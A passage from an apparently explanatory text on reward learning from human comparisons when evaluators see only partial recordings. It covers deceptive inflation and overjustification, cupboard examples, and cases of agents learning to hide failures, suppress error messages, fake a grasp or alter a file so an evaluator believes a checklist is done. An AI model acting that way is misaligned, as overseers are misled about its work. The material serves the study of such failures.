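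*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes, classifies the case as an exploit of human perception. The video may have hidden the ball's distance, or the evaluators may have overlooked it. The distinction does not affect the theory, because evaluators' answers depend only on what they believe after watching.

### What the program learns from these answers

When the evaluator sees everything, inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts the share of answers favoring one trajectory into the difference between the two trajectories' true returns. If the recording leaves something out, the same calculation can produce a different quantity.

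Write $O(\tau)$ for the recording that trajectory $\tau$ produces. As before, Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator compares expected returns, using a belief $B$ about what happened. The program doesn't know this and treats the answers as comparisons of the trajectories themselves. With unlimited answers it obtains

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P} = G_{\text{obs}}(A) - G_{\text{obs}}(B), \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau').$$

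$G_{\text{obs}}$ is the *observation return*, the return that the evaluator expects a trajectory to have based only on its recording. Two trajectories with the same recording have the same observation return, even if their true returns differ greatly. When the program trains a policy $\pi$ on what it has learned, it maximises the average observation return $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ rather than the average true return $J(\pi)$.

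More comparisons only make the estimate of $G_{\text{obs}}$ more precise, so they don't fix this problem. Comparing whole trajectories fixes it only if the hidden fact comes into view before the recording ends.

The derivation holds only if each trajectory always produces the same recording. With a noisy camera, the probability of an answer is an average over several possible recordings, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. The program must also be able to assign any value to any trajectory. A network that scores each step separately and adds up the scores may only be able to approximate $G_{\text{obs}}$, a complication that Lang and colleagues set aside.

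### A glass in a cupboard

In a constructed example with made-up numbers, a robot puts a glass in a cupboard while a camera records from outside. Leaving the glass in view with the door open has a return of 4. Placing it well at the back and closing the door has a return of 5. Toppling it and closing the door has a return of −3. The arm blocks the view on the way in, so the recordings of the last two outcomes are identical.

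Suppose an evaluator who sees the closed door assigns probability $q$ to a toppled glass. The evaluator then values the recording at $5(1-q) - 3q = 5 - 8q$.

| Outcome | True return | Evaluator's value at $q = 0.05$ | Evaluator's value at $q = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In view, door open | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Placed well, door closed | 5 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Toppled, door closed | −3 | 4.6 | 3 |

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes with two numbers per trajectory, an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

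$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\, G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)).$$

At $q = 0.05$, the evaluator overestimates the toppled glass by 7.6 and underestimates the well-placed one by 0.4. Averaging these errors over the trajectories a policy $\pi$ produces gives $\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\overline{E}^-(\pi)$.

Now suppose the robot is clumsy and topples the glass whenever it reaches for the back of the cupboard. Leaving the glass in view has a true return of 4, while toppling it has a return of −3. But an evaluator with $q = 0.05$ values the closed door at 4.6 and, at $\beta = 1$, prefers it to the glass in view in about 65 of 100 comparisons. This preference is mild, but a policy that maximises the learned return acts on it every time, so the robot learns to topple the glass and shut the door.

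This is *deceptive inflation*, which occurs when a policy has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than a reference policy. Here the reference is the truly best policy, which leaves the glass in view. Compared with that policy, the trained robot raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 7.6 and $J_{\text{obs}}$ from 4 to 4.6, while the true return drops by 7. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive because the policy systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

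A more skilful robot can place the glass properly at the back, for a true return of 5. This time the evaluator is more suspicious, with $q = 0.25$, and values the closed door at only 3. So the robot learns to leave the glass in view at the front with the door open, and its true return falls from 5 to 4.

Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower true return. In the example, the underestimation falls from 2 to 0, so the evaluator now has an accurate picture of the robot's work, but the work is worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

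Staying in view can also hurt the performance of real teams. *In View or Out of View?* (2026) used 12 participants to test robot policies that account for a person's field of view. In one of its two tasks, keeping the robot's actions within view led to the most collisions and the least distance covered. The robots did not learn from comparisons, so the result shows only that staying in view can hurt performance. A robot trained by suspicious evaluators might perform worse for the same reason.

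The switch happens at $q = 1/8$, where the evaluator values the closed door at exactly 4. If $q$ is lower, the clumsy robot learns to hide a toppled glass, and if it is higher, the skilful robot wastes effort on making its work visible. How suspicious the evaluator should be therefore depends on what the robot can do behind the door, which the recording doesn't show.

A trusting evaluator isn't safe with the skilful robot either. At $q = 0.05$ the robot learns to close the door, but placing the glass well and toppling it both earn 4.6. Because the evaluator's answers don't reward care, chance in training determines whether the robot learns to place the glass well or topple it.

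### Why at least one of them occurs

Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover every case in which such training goes wrong. The theorem assumes that:

- each state always produces the same observation, so each trajectory has one recording;
- the policy sees the full state, while the evaluator sees only the recording;
- the evaluator answers by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to expected returns;
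- the program has unlimited comparisons, interprets them as if the evaluator saw everything, and finds a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$.

Suppose a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not the true return, and a policy $\pi^*$ maximizes the true return but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

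The proof takes a few lines. An evaluator can't overestimate and underestimate the same trajectory, so one of the two errors is always zero and their difference is $G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)$. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

From $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, the average observation return rises and the average true return falls, so the difference between them grows. That difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. If overestimation rises, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ shows deceptive inflation, because its average observation return is also higher. If underestimation falls, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ shows overjustification, because its average true return is also lower.

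In the cupboard example, overestimation alone raises the right side from 0 to 7.6 for the clumsy robot, and underestimation alone raises it from −2 to 0 for the skilful one.

The theorem's proof is nearly routine. The argument depends mostly on the earlier step, which shows that ordinary reward learning ends up maximising $J_{\text{obs}}$. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is or how often it happens, and it doesn't apply if the policy that looks best is also the best. The algebra doesn't require the robot to see everything, only that both policies come from the same set of available ones, so it also covers a clumsy robot with two options.

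The problem remains when a designer skips the reward function and trains a policy directly on comparisons. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to these methods because they maximise an implicit reward that fits the same answers.

They also construct cases that show how little one can infer from the evaluator's error alone. In one, the evaluator overrates the trained policy, but it is still the best available. In another, the evaluator underrates the trained policy, but a better one exists, because the best action looks the same to the evaluator as a disastrous one. Finding that people overrate a robot is therefore not enough to conclude that training went wrong. One also has to know what a better policy would have done and how people would have judged it.

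The incentive also applies to events the policy did not cause. In a small example with three states, some runs start badly by chance, and the policy gives up return to hide the bad start. With different rewards, it gives up return to reveal a good one. For the same reason, a household robot that found a cracked glass in the rack might put it in the cupboard and shut the door instead of setting it aside for someone to throw away.

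### Could a better-informed evaluator prevent this?

The cupboard example may seem unfair to the evaluator because it assumes they still believe a closed door hides a toppled glass only 5% of the time, even though the clumsy robot topples the glass every time.

Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$ for every policy if the evaluator is ideal, meaning one who knows the robot's exact policy and how the world responds to it, and who updates by Bayes' rule. Such an evaluator may overestimate some trajectories and underestimate others, but these errors cancel out because the evaluator's beliefs match how often each outcome lies behind each recording. An evaluator who knows that the clumsy robot always topples the glass has $q = 1$ and values its closed door at −3.

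They call these assumptions unrealistic. The policy changes throughout training, so the evaluator would have to know each new version as soon as it existed. A belief that was once accurate can become badly wrong because of the training it guided. For example, perhaps one closed door in twenty hid a toppled glass at the start, but that share can change as the policy learns from the evaluator's judgments.

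Evaluators couldn't teach the robot to be careful from these recordings even if they knew its policy perfectly. Suppose the skilful robot places the glass well behind the door in 95% of runs and topples it in 5%. An evaluator with $q = 0.05$ is right on average, since $0.95 \times 5 - 0.05 \times 3 = 4.6$. But this evaluator gives each of these runs 4.6, whether or not the glass topples, so the comparisons contain no information that would help the robot topple fewer glasses. The evaluator could use what they know to judge which of two whole policies is better, but they wouldn't need recordings for that.

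Real people are somewhere in between. They don't know the policy, but eventually someone opens the cupboard. Suppose the evaluator's $q$ then rises from 0.05 to 0.5, which lowers the value of a closed door from 4.6 to 1. New answers then favour the open door about 95% of the time, but the old answers are still in the training set. If the program fits all of them together, the learned reward won't favour the open door until the new answers make up about a quarter of the total. With 700 old answers about this choice, that takes roughly 225 new ones, and the robot may keep toppling glasses in the meantime.

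Once evaluators become suspicious of work they cannot see, they penalize good work too. At $q = 0.5$, a robot that has since learned to place glasses perfectly at the back would be trained to stop doing so. Showing evaluators the current policy's typical attempts, as Dandekar and colleagues advise, should help keep $q$ accurate. In the cupboard example, evaluators would need to see what was behind the door.

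Sometimes no degree of suspicion from evaluators will make the robot prefer a real grasp. In the robot hand example, again with made-up numbers, holding the ball is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. A real grasp succeeds in 60% of attempts and visibly fails in the rest, while hovering in front of the ball looks the same as a successful grasp 95% of the time. If evaluators believe what they see with probability $p$ when the grasp looks successful, attempting a real grasp earns $0.6p$ on average and hovering earns $0.95p$, so hovering earns more for any $p$ above zero. At $p = 0$ both earn nothing, and the robot has no reason to attempt either.

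Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, and drop the assumption that the evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Whatever probabilities the evaluator chooses for the answers, the resulting reward doesn't single out the best policy. This helps answer the objection that their model of human judgement is too simple. They acknowledge that the model is unrealistic, but they consider it optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

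A related objection is that nobody really carries a probability distribution over entire trajectories in their head. Lang and Forré agree. They think people judge by higher-level features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, and form beliefs about those. But the failures don't depend on elaborate beliefs. In the cupboard, a single number about a single feature, whether the glass is standing, was enough to produce both. (If the program knew that number it could interpret the answers differently, although some returns might still remain undetermined.)

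### What the evidence consists of

Very little of the evidence comes from people judging robots. The clearest case is the robot hand, which people's answers trained to look successful, but it is a single anecdote about a simulated hand. OpenAI's account includes an animation of the behaviour but doesn't report how many evaluators were fooled, how often, or what a second camera would have changed.

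*Task Success Prediction for Open-Vocabulary Manipulation Based on Multi-Level Aligned Representations* (2024) gives some direct evidence that people misjudge robots they can't see properly. It compared people's judgements of robot attempts with the true outcomes, but did not train on those judgements. In one published error, a robot had to fetch a can of 7up from the bottom shelf of a fridge, and it was hard to make out the label or where the can had come from. In another, the robot had picked up a red mug that was mostly hidden from view. People judged both attempts as failures, although both had succeeded. Training on underestimates like these would push a robot towards displaying its successes, but two examples aren't enough to tell how common such errors are.

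Evaluators often cannot see everything they need to judge a task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, labelled 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. More than a third of the single camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task, though insufficient evidence was rare. A designer who relies on one camera should therefore expect evaluators to guess at some of what happened in many recordings, but at all of it in only a few.

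Lang and colleagues ran their experiments with a simulated evaluator that judged software installations from a log, not with human evaluators or robots. In one task, the agent could suppress error messages, and it learned to do so when the evaluator wasn't suspicious enough of a missing message. In the other, successful installations left no trace in the log by default. When the evaluator was too sceptical of installations that left no trace, the agent learned to print long logs, which the evaluator disliked reading. The researchers varied the evaluator's belief and the size of the penalties, and the agent's behaviour switched where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the second task. This confirms that the mathematics describes the training procedure, but it can't show whether people hold beliefs of this kind, because the researchers programmed the evaluator's beliefs.

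Lang and Forré list several other cases. In one, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model changed a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed that a checklist was complete. Only one of these other cases involved real people, who had limited time or expertise to judge a language model's answers and programs and came to believe that it performed better than it did. That supports the general idea that training can exploit human error, but the cause was different, because more time would have helped those people and would not help an evaluator whose view is blocked.

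The nearest thing to a measurement on a physical robot uses a learned reward model as the evaluator. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores that the reward model Robometer assigned to its videos. The share of successful attempts rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the share in which the arm failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm:

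| Policy on the real arm | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials. The last two rows differ by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

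Nothing was hidden in this case, since the frames showed which drawer had opened. The reward model still overestimated attempts that opened the wrong drawer, and training made them more common. The success rate also rose, because most failures before training made little progress and scored low, so both successes and wrong-drawer attempts could replace them. A designer who checked only the success rate would have concluded that training had gone well.

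It's hard to say how people would have done in the reward model's place. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three current reward models over-rewarded behaviour that human evaluators would penalise, including shortcuts that only appear to complete the task. People would probably have noticed the wrong drawer. But their advantage depends on the error being visible, and a person watching a closed cupboard door has no more information than the reward model.

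A direct test would be to train two copies of the same robot arm to put away glasses. One copy would learn from people who compare recordings taken from outside the cupboard, and the other from people who also see inside it. The researchers would then count the toppled glasses in each cupboard.

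## Collecting comparisons: pairs, camera views and answer options

An evaluator's answers depend on their preferences, which two attempts they see, where the camera was and which answers they can give. The designer settles the last three before collecting the first comparison.

### Choosing the pairs

The simplest method, picking pairs at random, needs no computation. But most attempts fail early in training, so a random pair often shows two arms that never reach the glass. Since an answer gives at most one bit, many designers have the program search for more informative pairs.

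The program keeps a belief $b(w)$, a probability for each candidate reward function $w$. Each candidate gives an answer $q$ a probability $P(q \mid w)$, usually by the Bradley–Terry formula. The program's overall prediction is the average of these probabilities weighted by $b(w)$, $P(q) = \sum_w b(w)\,P(q \mid w)$.

*Volume removal*, the method Sadigh and colleagues used for their simulated cars, multiplies each candidate's probability by $P(q \mid w)$ after an answer. The total then falls from 1 to $P(q)$, and the program picks the pair with the largest expected fall,

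$$\sum_q P(q)\,\big(1-P(q)\big) = 1 - \sum_q P(q)^2.$$

With two possible answers, this score is highest when the program considers them equally likely. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) proves that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score, even though the answer reveals nothing, because every candidate reward function gives both answers the same probability. Near-identical pairs have almost the same problem. For example, a program learning how fast a car should merge might ask people to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour.

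Bıyık and colleagues propose *information gain* instead:

$$I = H(q) - \sum_w b(w)\,H(q \mid w), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_q P(q)\log_2 P(q).$$

$H(q)$ is the program's uncertainty about the answer, in bits. $H(q \mid w)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator's reward function were known, so it measures how unsure the evaluator is. The best pairs are therefore ones where the program can't predict the answer but the evaluator can answer easily.

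Here is a small case with made-up numbers. Two candidate rewards for the glass-carrying arm each have probability 0.5. Both give 5 for placing the glass and −0.1 per step. Under the "careful" candidate, knocking over another glass costs 2, and under the "fast" candidate it costs nothing. With $\beta = 1$:

| Pair | Chance of choosing the first, "careful" | Chance of choosing the first, "fast" | Volume removed | Information gain |
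|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same attempt twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 20 steps and no knocks, against 10 steps and one knock | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
| 40 steps and no knocks, against 10 steps and three knocks | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |

Volume removal scores the three pairs equally. Information gain is highest for the last pair, where a single answer raises the probability of one candidate to 0.95.

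All of this assumes that the evaluator sees everything. Suppose the arm blocks the view of the falling glasses in the last pair, and an evaluator who wants care believes that nothing fell. The quick attempt then looks worth 4 and the slow one 1, so the evaluator chooses the quick one about 95% of the time. That choice leads the program to raise the probability of the "fast" candidate from 0.5 to 0.95, so the pair that was calculated to be the most informative is now the most misleading. A designer who selects pairs actively should therefore exclude those whose deciding moment is out of view, or calculate $P(q \mid w)$ from what the recording shows, which requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs.

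### What active selection achieves

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, a method that starts from demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons. A demonstration gives a rough initial belief about the reward, so the program doesn't use its first questions on implausible candidates. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. More demonstrations didn't always help. On a simulated arm that was hard to steer, three demonstrations did worse than one.

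Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a box. They used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and a standard method that learned from five demonstrations. They thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they preferred DemPref for future use. They didn't find DemPref significantly easier, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to produce each pair. One participant also found it hard to work out what the comparisons were about.

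That study used volume removal. A second study mixed 15 pairs chosen by volume removal with 15 chosen by information gain, without telling people which were which. Fifteen people judged two simulated tasks and 12 judged the real arm. They rated the information-gain pairs easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, they also reported fewer information-gain pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the behaviour that resulted from those pairs.

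Bıyık and colleagues also provide a stopping rule. The designer assigns each question a cost, such as the evaluator's time, and the program stops when no remaining pair has an information gain above its cost. If the program overestimates what people can see, it will overestimate the gain and keep asking questions.

Good questions can't make up for a reward model that is too simple. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, had a robot learn a version of mini-golf in which each of 10 people privately assigned scores to eight targets. The robot controlled the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward can only favour extremes, such as the hardest shot or the one furthest to the left, so it can't single out a target in the middle. A Gaussian process, a flexible model that also tracks its own uncertainty, can. Each method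 had 15 comparisons per person:

| Reward model and choice of pairs | Correct predictions of new answers | Rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random pairs | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The predictions were tested on only five questions per person, but the ratings also favored the flexible model. Its average rating with random pairs was better than the linear model's with carefully chosen pairs.

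*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly what people will find easy. Its program selects segments in which the gripper moves a lot, then pairs segments in which it moves in different directions. The program also gives the robot a bonus for exploring situations similar to those in the comparisons. On six simulated tasks with doors, windows and a handle, the average success rate was 97%, compared with 54% for the method it builds on. The limit was 250 comparisons for four of the tasks and 1,000 for the other two. Using policies trained in simulation, a real arm opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts and closed a box in 60%, compared with at most 55% and 35% for the other methods.

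The exploration bonus accounts for part of the gain, as each component helped when the researchers tested it alone. More importantly, all the answers came from a script that read the true reward, so no pair was harder to judge than another. The results therefore show that these pairs are useful for learning, but they don't show whether people judge them more accurately. Selecting for movement could also backfire when the important event is a force, as when a gripper slowly crushes a cup while barely moving.

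### Choosing what to show

Once the program has picked two attempts, the designer must decide how to show them. Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, had 24 people in virtual reality watch a robot drive past a group of pedestrians. The participants saw the same paths from overhead, from the position of the nearest pedestrian, about a metre away, and from that of the farthest, about 2.5 metres away. They found the robot significantly more disturbing from the nearest position than from either of the others. Designers who tune a robot on an overhead map could easily miss this difference.

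A change in ratings doesn't necessarily change a comparison. If standing closer makes two paths look worse by the same amount, people will still prefer the same one. Agrawal and colleagues avoided comparisons because a choice between two paths doesn't show whether either is acceptable. That objection is fair, and a designer can address it by occasionally asking for a rating as well.

One way to choose a camera is to count the mistakes people make when using it. *Best Viewpoints for External Robots or Sensors Assisting Other Robots* (2020) measured how well 31 people performed simulated robot tasks from 30 viewpoints, counting errors such as collisions and falls. It rated the viewpoints separately for reaching, passing through gaps, handling objects and crossing terrain. The same approach would work for comparisons. Researchers could film some attempts whose outcomes are known, ask people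 factual questions such as whether the gripper touched the glass, and keep the cameras that lead to the fewest wrong answers.

Asking people which view they like is less reliable. In *VISTA* (2026), which plans the path of a moving camera, 21 people rated camera paths for smoothness, spatial context and freedom from obstruction. Such ratings are useful for judging comfort, but a view can seem clear and still mislead, as it did when the simulated hand appeared to hold the ball. None of these three studies tested whether a different camera changes which of two robot attempts people prefer, so the size of that effect remains uncertain.

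Several synchronised views help if each covers something the others miss, so a second camera outside a closed cupboard adds little. Both attempts need the same views, because otherwise people may favour the one they can see better. They also need the same playback speed. Fast playback saves time but can hide a brief collision, so it makes sense to slow down both recordings around moments of contact.

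Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins. Participants said they would consider contact force and power use, which video doesn't show, if they had that information. A display beside the video could show gripper force. Raw measurements may not help, though, since some participants found specialised robot metrics hard to interpret or unimportant. A plain description, such as "pressed the glass hard enough to crack it", is easier to judge than a graph of torques.

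Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling system that marks key moments in each video and highlights features that are far from average, such as an unusually close pass to the table edge. It also adjusts the order of the pairs and monitors attention. They compared it with an ordinary interface in a test where 42 people each judged 105 pairs. People using the new system answered more consistently and reported noticing more details. They also took longer, but their mental effort was not significantly higher.

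The system changed several things at once, so the test can't show how much the highlights contributed. People may also agree more without being more accurate, simply because the screen draws everyone's attention to the same feature, such as the distance from the table edge. The features came from the simulator's complete record of positions and speeds, whereas a display on a real robot can only show what its sensors measured.

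A photograph of the result may be the easiest addition. If a person opens the cupboard after each attempt and photographs the inside, the evaluator no longer has to guess whether the glass is standing. The reward model's data should also include the photograph, or a label based on it. Otherwise the model will receive different answers for records it cannot distinguish.

### Choosing which answers to allow

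Many interfaces offer two buttons, one for each attempt. Bıyık and colleagues add a third, "about equal", for returns that are too close to tell apart. With a smallest noticeable difference $\delta$ and $\beta = 1$, their model is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\delta - (G(A)-G(B))\big)}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \big(e^{2\delta}-1\big)\,P(A)\,P(B),$$

where $P(B)$ has the same form as $P(A)$ with the returns exchanged. At $\delta = 1$, people choose "about equal" 46% of the time when the returns match, but only 10% of the time when they differ by 3. The answer is therefore real evidence that the returns are close. In simulations, the extra button also reduced the number of wrong answers.

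Judging two trajectories equal is different from being unable to compare them. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli represent preferences as a *partial preorder*, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. Two trajectories are equivalent if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is.

A small improvement can show whether two options are equally good or the evaluator can't compare them. Suppose one arm is slow and gentle, another is fast and rough, and an evaluator can't say which is better. If they were equally good, making the fast arm slightly faster would make it better than the slow one. But the evaluator may still be undecided, in which case the two weren't equal.

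No single score can represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked. If the slow and fast arms had equal scores, improving the fast arm would rank it above the slow one. Drago and colleagues instead use a list of scores, and count one trajectory as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every item. With made-up scores for speed and gentleness, the slow arm might get (1, 3), the fast arm (3, 1) and the improved fast arm (4, 1). The improved arm beats the original fast arm but remains incomparable with the slow one. Such a list always exists for a finite set of trajectories, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

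Recording that two trajectories are incomparable keeps the program from setting an arbitrary tradeoff between gentleness and speed. The person choosing the robot's policy still has to decide how much speed to give up for gentleness.

An evaluator who answers "I can't tell from this view" may firmly prefer a standing glass to a toppled one but not know which trajectory left the glass standing. Another camera could show which one did, but no camera would help an evaluator who is torn between speed and gentleness. An interface for partly hidden tasks should therefore offer a separate answer for each case.

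Researchers often merge or discard these answers. Ni and colleagues record "incomparable" as half a vote for each attempt. The loss is then smallest when the predicted returns are equal, so the program learns that the attempts are equally good. This is appropriate for a tie, but when the evaluator couldn't see the outcome, the program can learn that a toppled glass is as good as a standing one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* leaves out "can't tell" answers, which avoids the false tie but leaves the program without information about hidden outcomes.

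Forcing people to choose is usually worse. Suppose an evaluator picks the better of two attempts 95% of the time when the outcome is visible, which corresponds to a return difference of 3. If the view is blocked in 40 of 100 such comparisons and the evaluator guesses, the evaluator will pick the better attempt only 77% of the time overall. A program with no record of which views were blocked will infer a difference of only 1.2, because it treats the guesses as evidence of a weak preference.

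People who can't see the result of each attempt may not guess at random. If they pick the faster attempt 80% of the time, the program assigns it a reward 1.4 higher than the slower one.

Comparative language can separate these cases. An evaluator might write "faster, but I couldn't see whether it hit the other glass", which gives a clear preference about speed and no information about damage. The named qualities in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* suit this kind of answer because each quality gets its own comparison. Bıyık studies other ways for people to convey more, such as ranking several attempts, choosing the best of many or saying how much better one is. Palan and colleagues ask for a ranking of three trajectories, which can provide up to 2.6 bits. Each of these formats still needs to let evaluators abstain.

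### Training the evaluators

Evaluators also need to know what they are judging. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether designers can steer people to judge by partial return (the rewards within a segment) or by regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best ones). Most of the experiments used the delivery game from Knox and colleagues' study, and each had a control group that received no steering.

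The first experiment displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside the video, with about 40 people per group. Both groups moved significantly towards the intended way of judging. This isn't practical for real robots, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the designer is trying to learn. The other experiments used methods that a designer could apply:

| Method | People per group | Intended way of judging | Did answers move towards it? | Did the program learn good behaviour more often? |
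|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the same game | 10 | Partial return | Yes | No, less often |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Regret | No | Yes |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | 9 | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 9 | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

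The researchers attribute the first "No" to a known weakness of partial return, which can fail to determine the best policy even when people's preferences follow partial return. In the second game, people who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the control group already judged largely by regret. The last column is based on reading learning curves by eye, so it is weaker evidence than the column before it.

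Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers asked 10 people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider the rewards and where the van ended up, but the answers moved significantly towards regret. A designer should test a question on a few people before using it for thousands of comparisons.

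These games were small and fully visible, and the choice of question probably matters more when something is hidden. Suppose a robot is looking for a cup in one of two closed cupboards and opens the wrong one first. The immediate outcome is bad, but the decision was reasonable if the robot had no evidence about where the cup was. Evaluators judging the decision need to know what the robot could see, so the interface should show them the robot's camera view and label it clearly. They need the most revealing view available if they are judging the outcome instead.

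### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Even trained evaluators make mistakes, and many programs treat mistakes as equally likely for every pair. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studies what happens when the chance of a mistake depends on the trajectories. In one example, the evaluator overlooks a soccer ball because it is barely visible in the recording.

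Suppose 200 of 1,000 comparisons involve a closed door, and people get 60% of those wrong but make no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 12%, but the program learns the wrong preference about closed doors because most of the answers about them are wrong. If the same errors were spread evenly across all the comparisons, most answers about every kind of pair would still be right.

In simulations of walking and running robots, Li and colleagues reversed 10% to 40% of a scripted evaluator's answers. Some errors were random, while others affected pairs that looked alike, differed in motor torque, or had similar predicted returns. They then trained policies with RIME, a method that discards or reverses answers that conflict with the reward model's predictions.

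At a 10% error rate, patterned errors did more harm than random ones in 83% of cases. On the running robot with 40% errors, the average return was 309 with random errors and close to zero when the errors affected pairs that were both similar and hard for the reward model to rank. But on the walking robot with 30% errors, torque-related errors did less harm than random ones, with returns of 625 versus 363. Returns varied widely across the five runs per setting. RIME also failed to come first in most settings on all three robots, even though its three competitors had no filter for wrong answers.

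Some patterned mistakes are fairly harmless. When a small vision-language model compared images of a pole-balancing task, it was wrong 46% of the time, yet the resulting policy did much better than with the same share of random errors. Most of the mistakes involved nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A hidden outcome is more dangerous because two recordings can look alike but have very different true returns.

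This also creates a problem for filters such as RIME. If most evaluators misjudge closed doors in the same way, the reward model will learn their mistake, and the filter may then reject the few correct answers. Active selection can make this worse, because volume removal favours pairs whose answers the reward model can't predict, and mistakes on such pairs were among the most harmful in these experiments. Li and colleagues didn't test human evaluators, so how often people make each kind of mistake is still unknown.

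### Errors to look for in the data

The most useful check is to show people a sample of the pairs again with a better view, such as from a camera inside the cupboard. If they change their answers much more often when the door was closed than when it was open, something important was missing from the original recordings. The sample should include some randomly picked pairs, since actively chosen pairs aren't typical of the robot's behaviour.

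The designer should also track how often people answer "I can't tell" for each version of the policy, even if those answers are later discarded. If the share rises during training, the robot may be moving its work out of view. If the share is close to zero on a task with obvious blind spots, people may be guessing.

Repeating some pairs later in the session can reveal fatigue or a change of standards. One participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues first considered knocking over a can a serious fault, because the robot might be unable to pick it up again. After seeing the robot grasp a fallen can, he gave the fault less weight. His early and late answers followed different standards, although neither set was careless. A practice round with a wide range of attempts would let people settle their standards before their answers count.

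Swapping left and right in the repeated pairs will show whether someone favours one side of the screen. Cycles, where a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, may be mistakes, but they can also mean the person is judging speed in one pair and gentleness in the next. Asking for the reason behind each choice helps distinguish the two.

These checks will work only if the designer stores each answer with the camera views, playback speed, displays, question wording and available buttons that the evaluator saw. What a preference for the closed door means depends on whether the evaluator saw inside the cupboard.

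## Modelling what the evaluator believed

If the designer has stored what each evaluator saw, the program can treat an answer as a judgement about what the evaluator thought had happened. Suppose someone prefers a recording that ends with a closed cupboard, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a toppled glass is behind the door. That person has chosen a gamble with a 90% chance of a well-placed glass and a 10% chance of a toppled one. Ordinary reward learning attributes the preference to whatever was really in the cupboard. Lang and colleagues work out how much a program could learn by attributing it to the gamble instead.

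### The belief matrix

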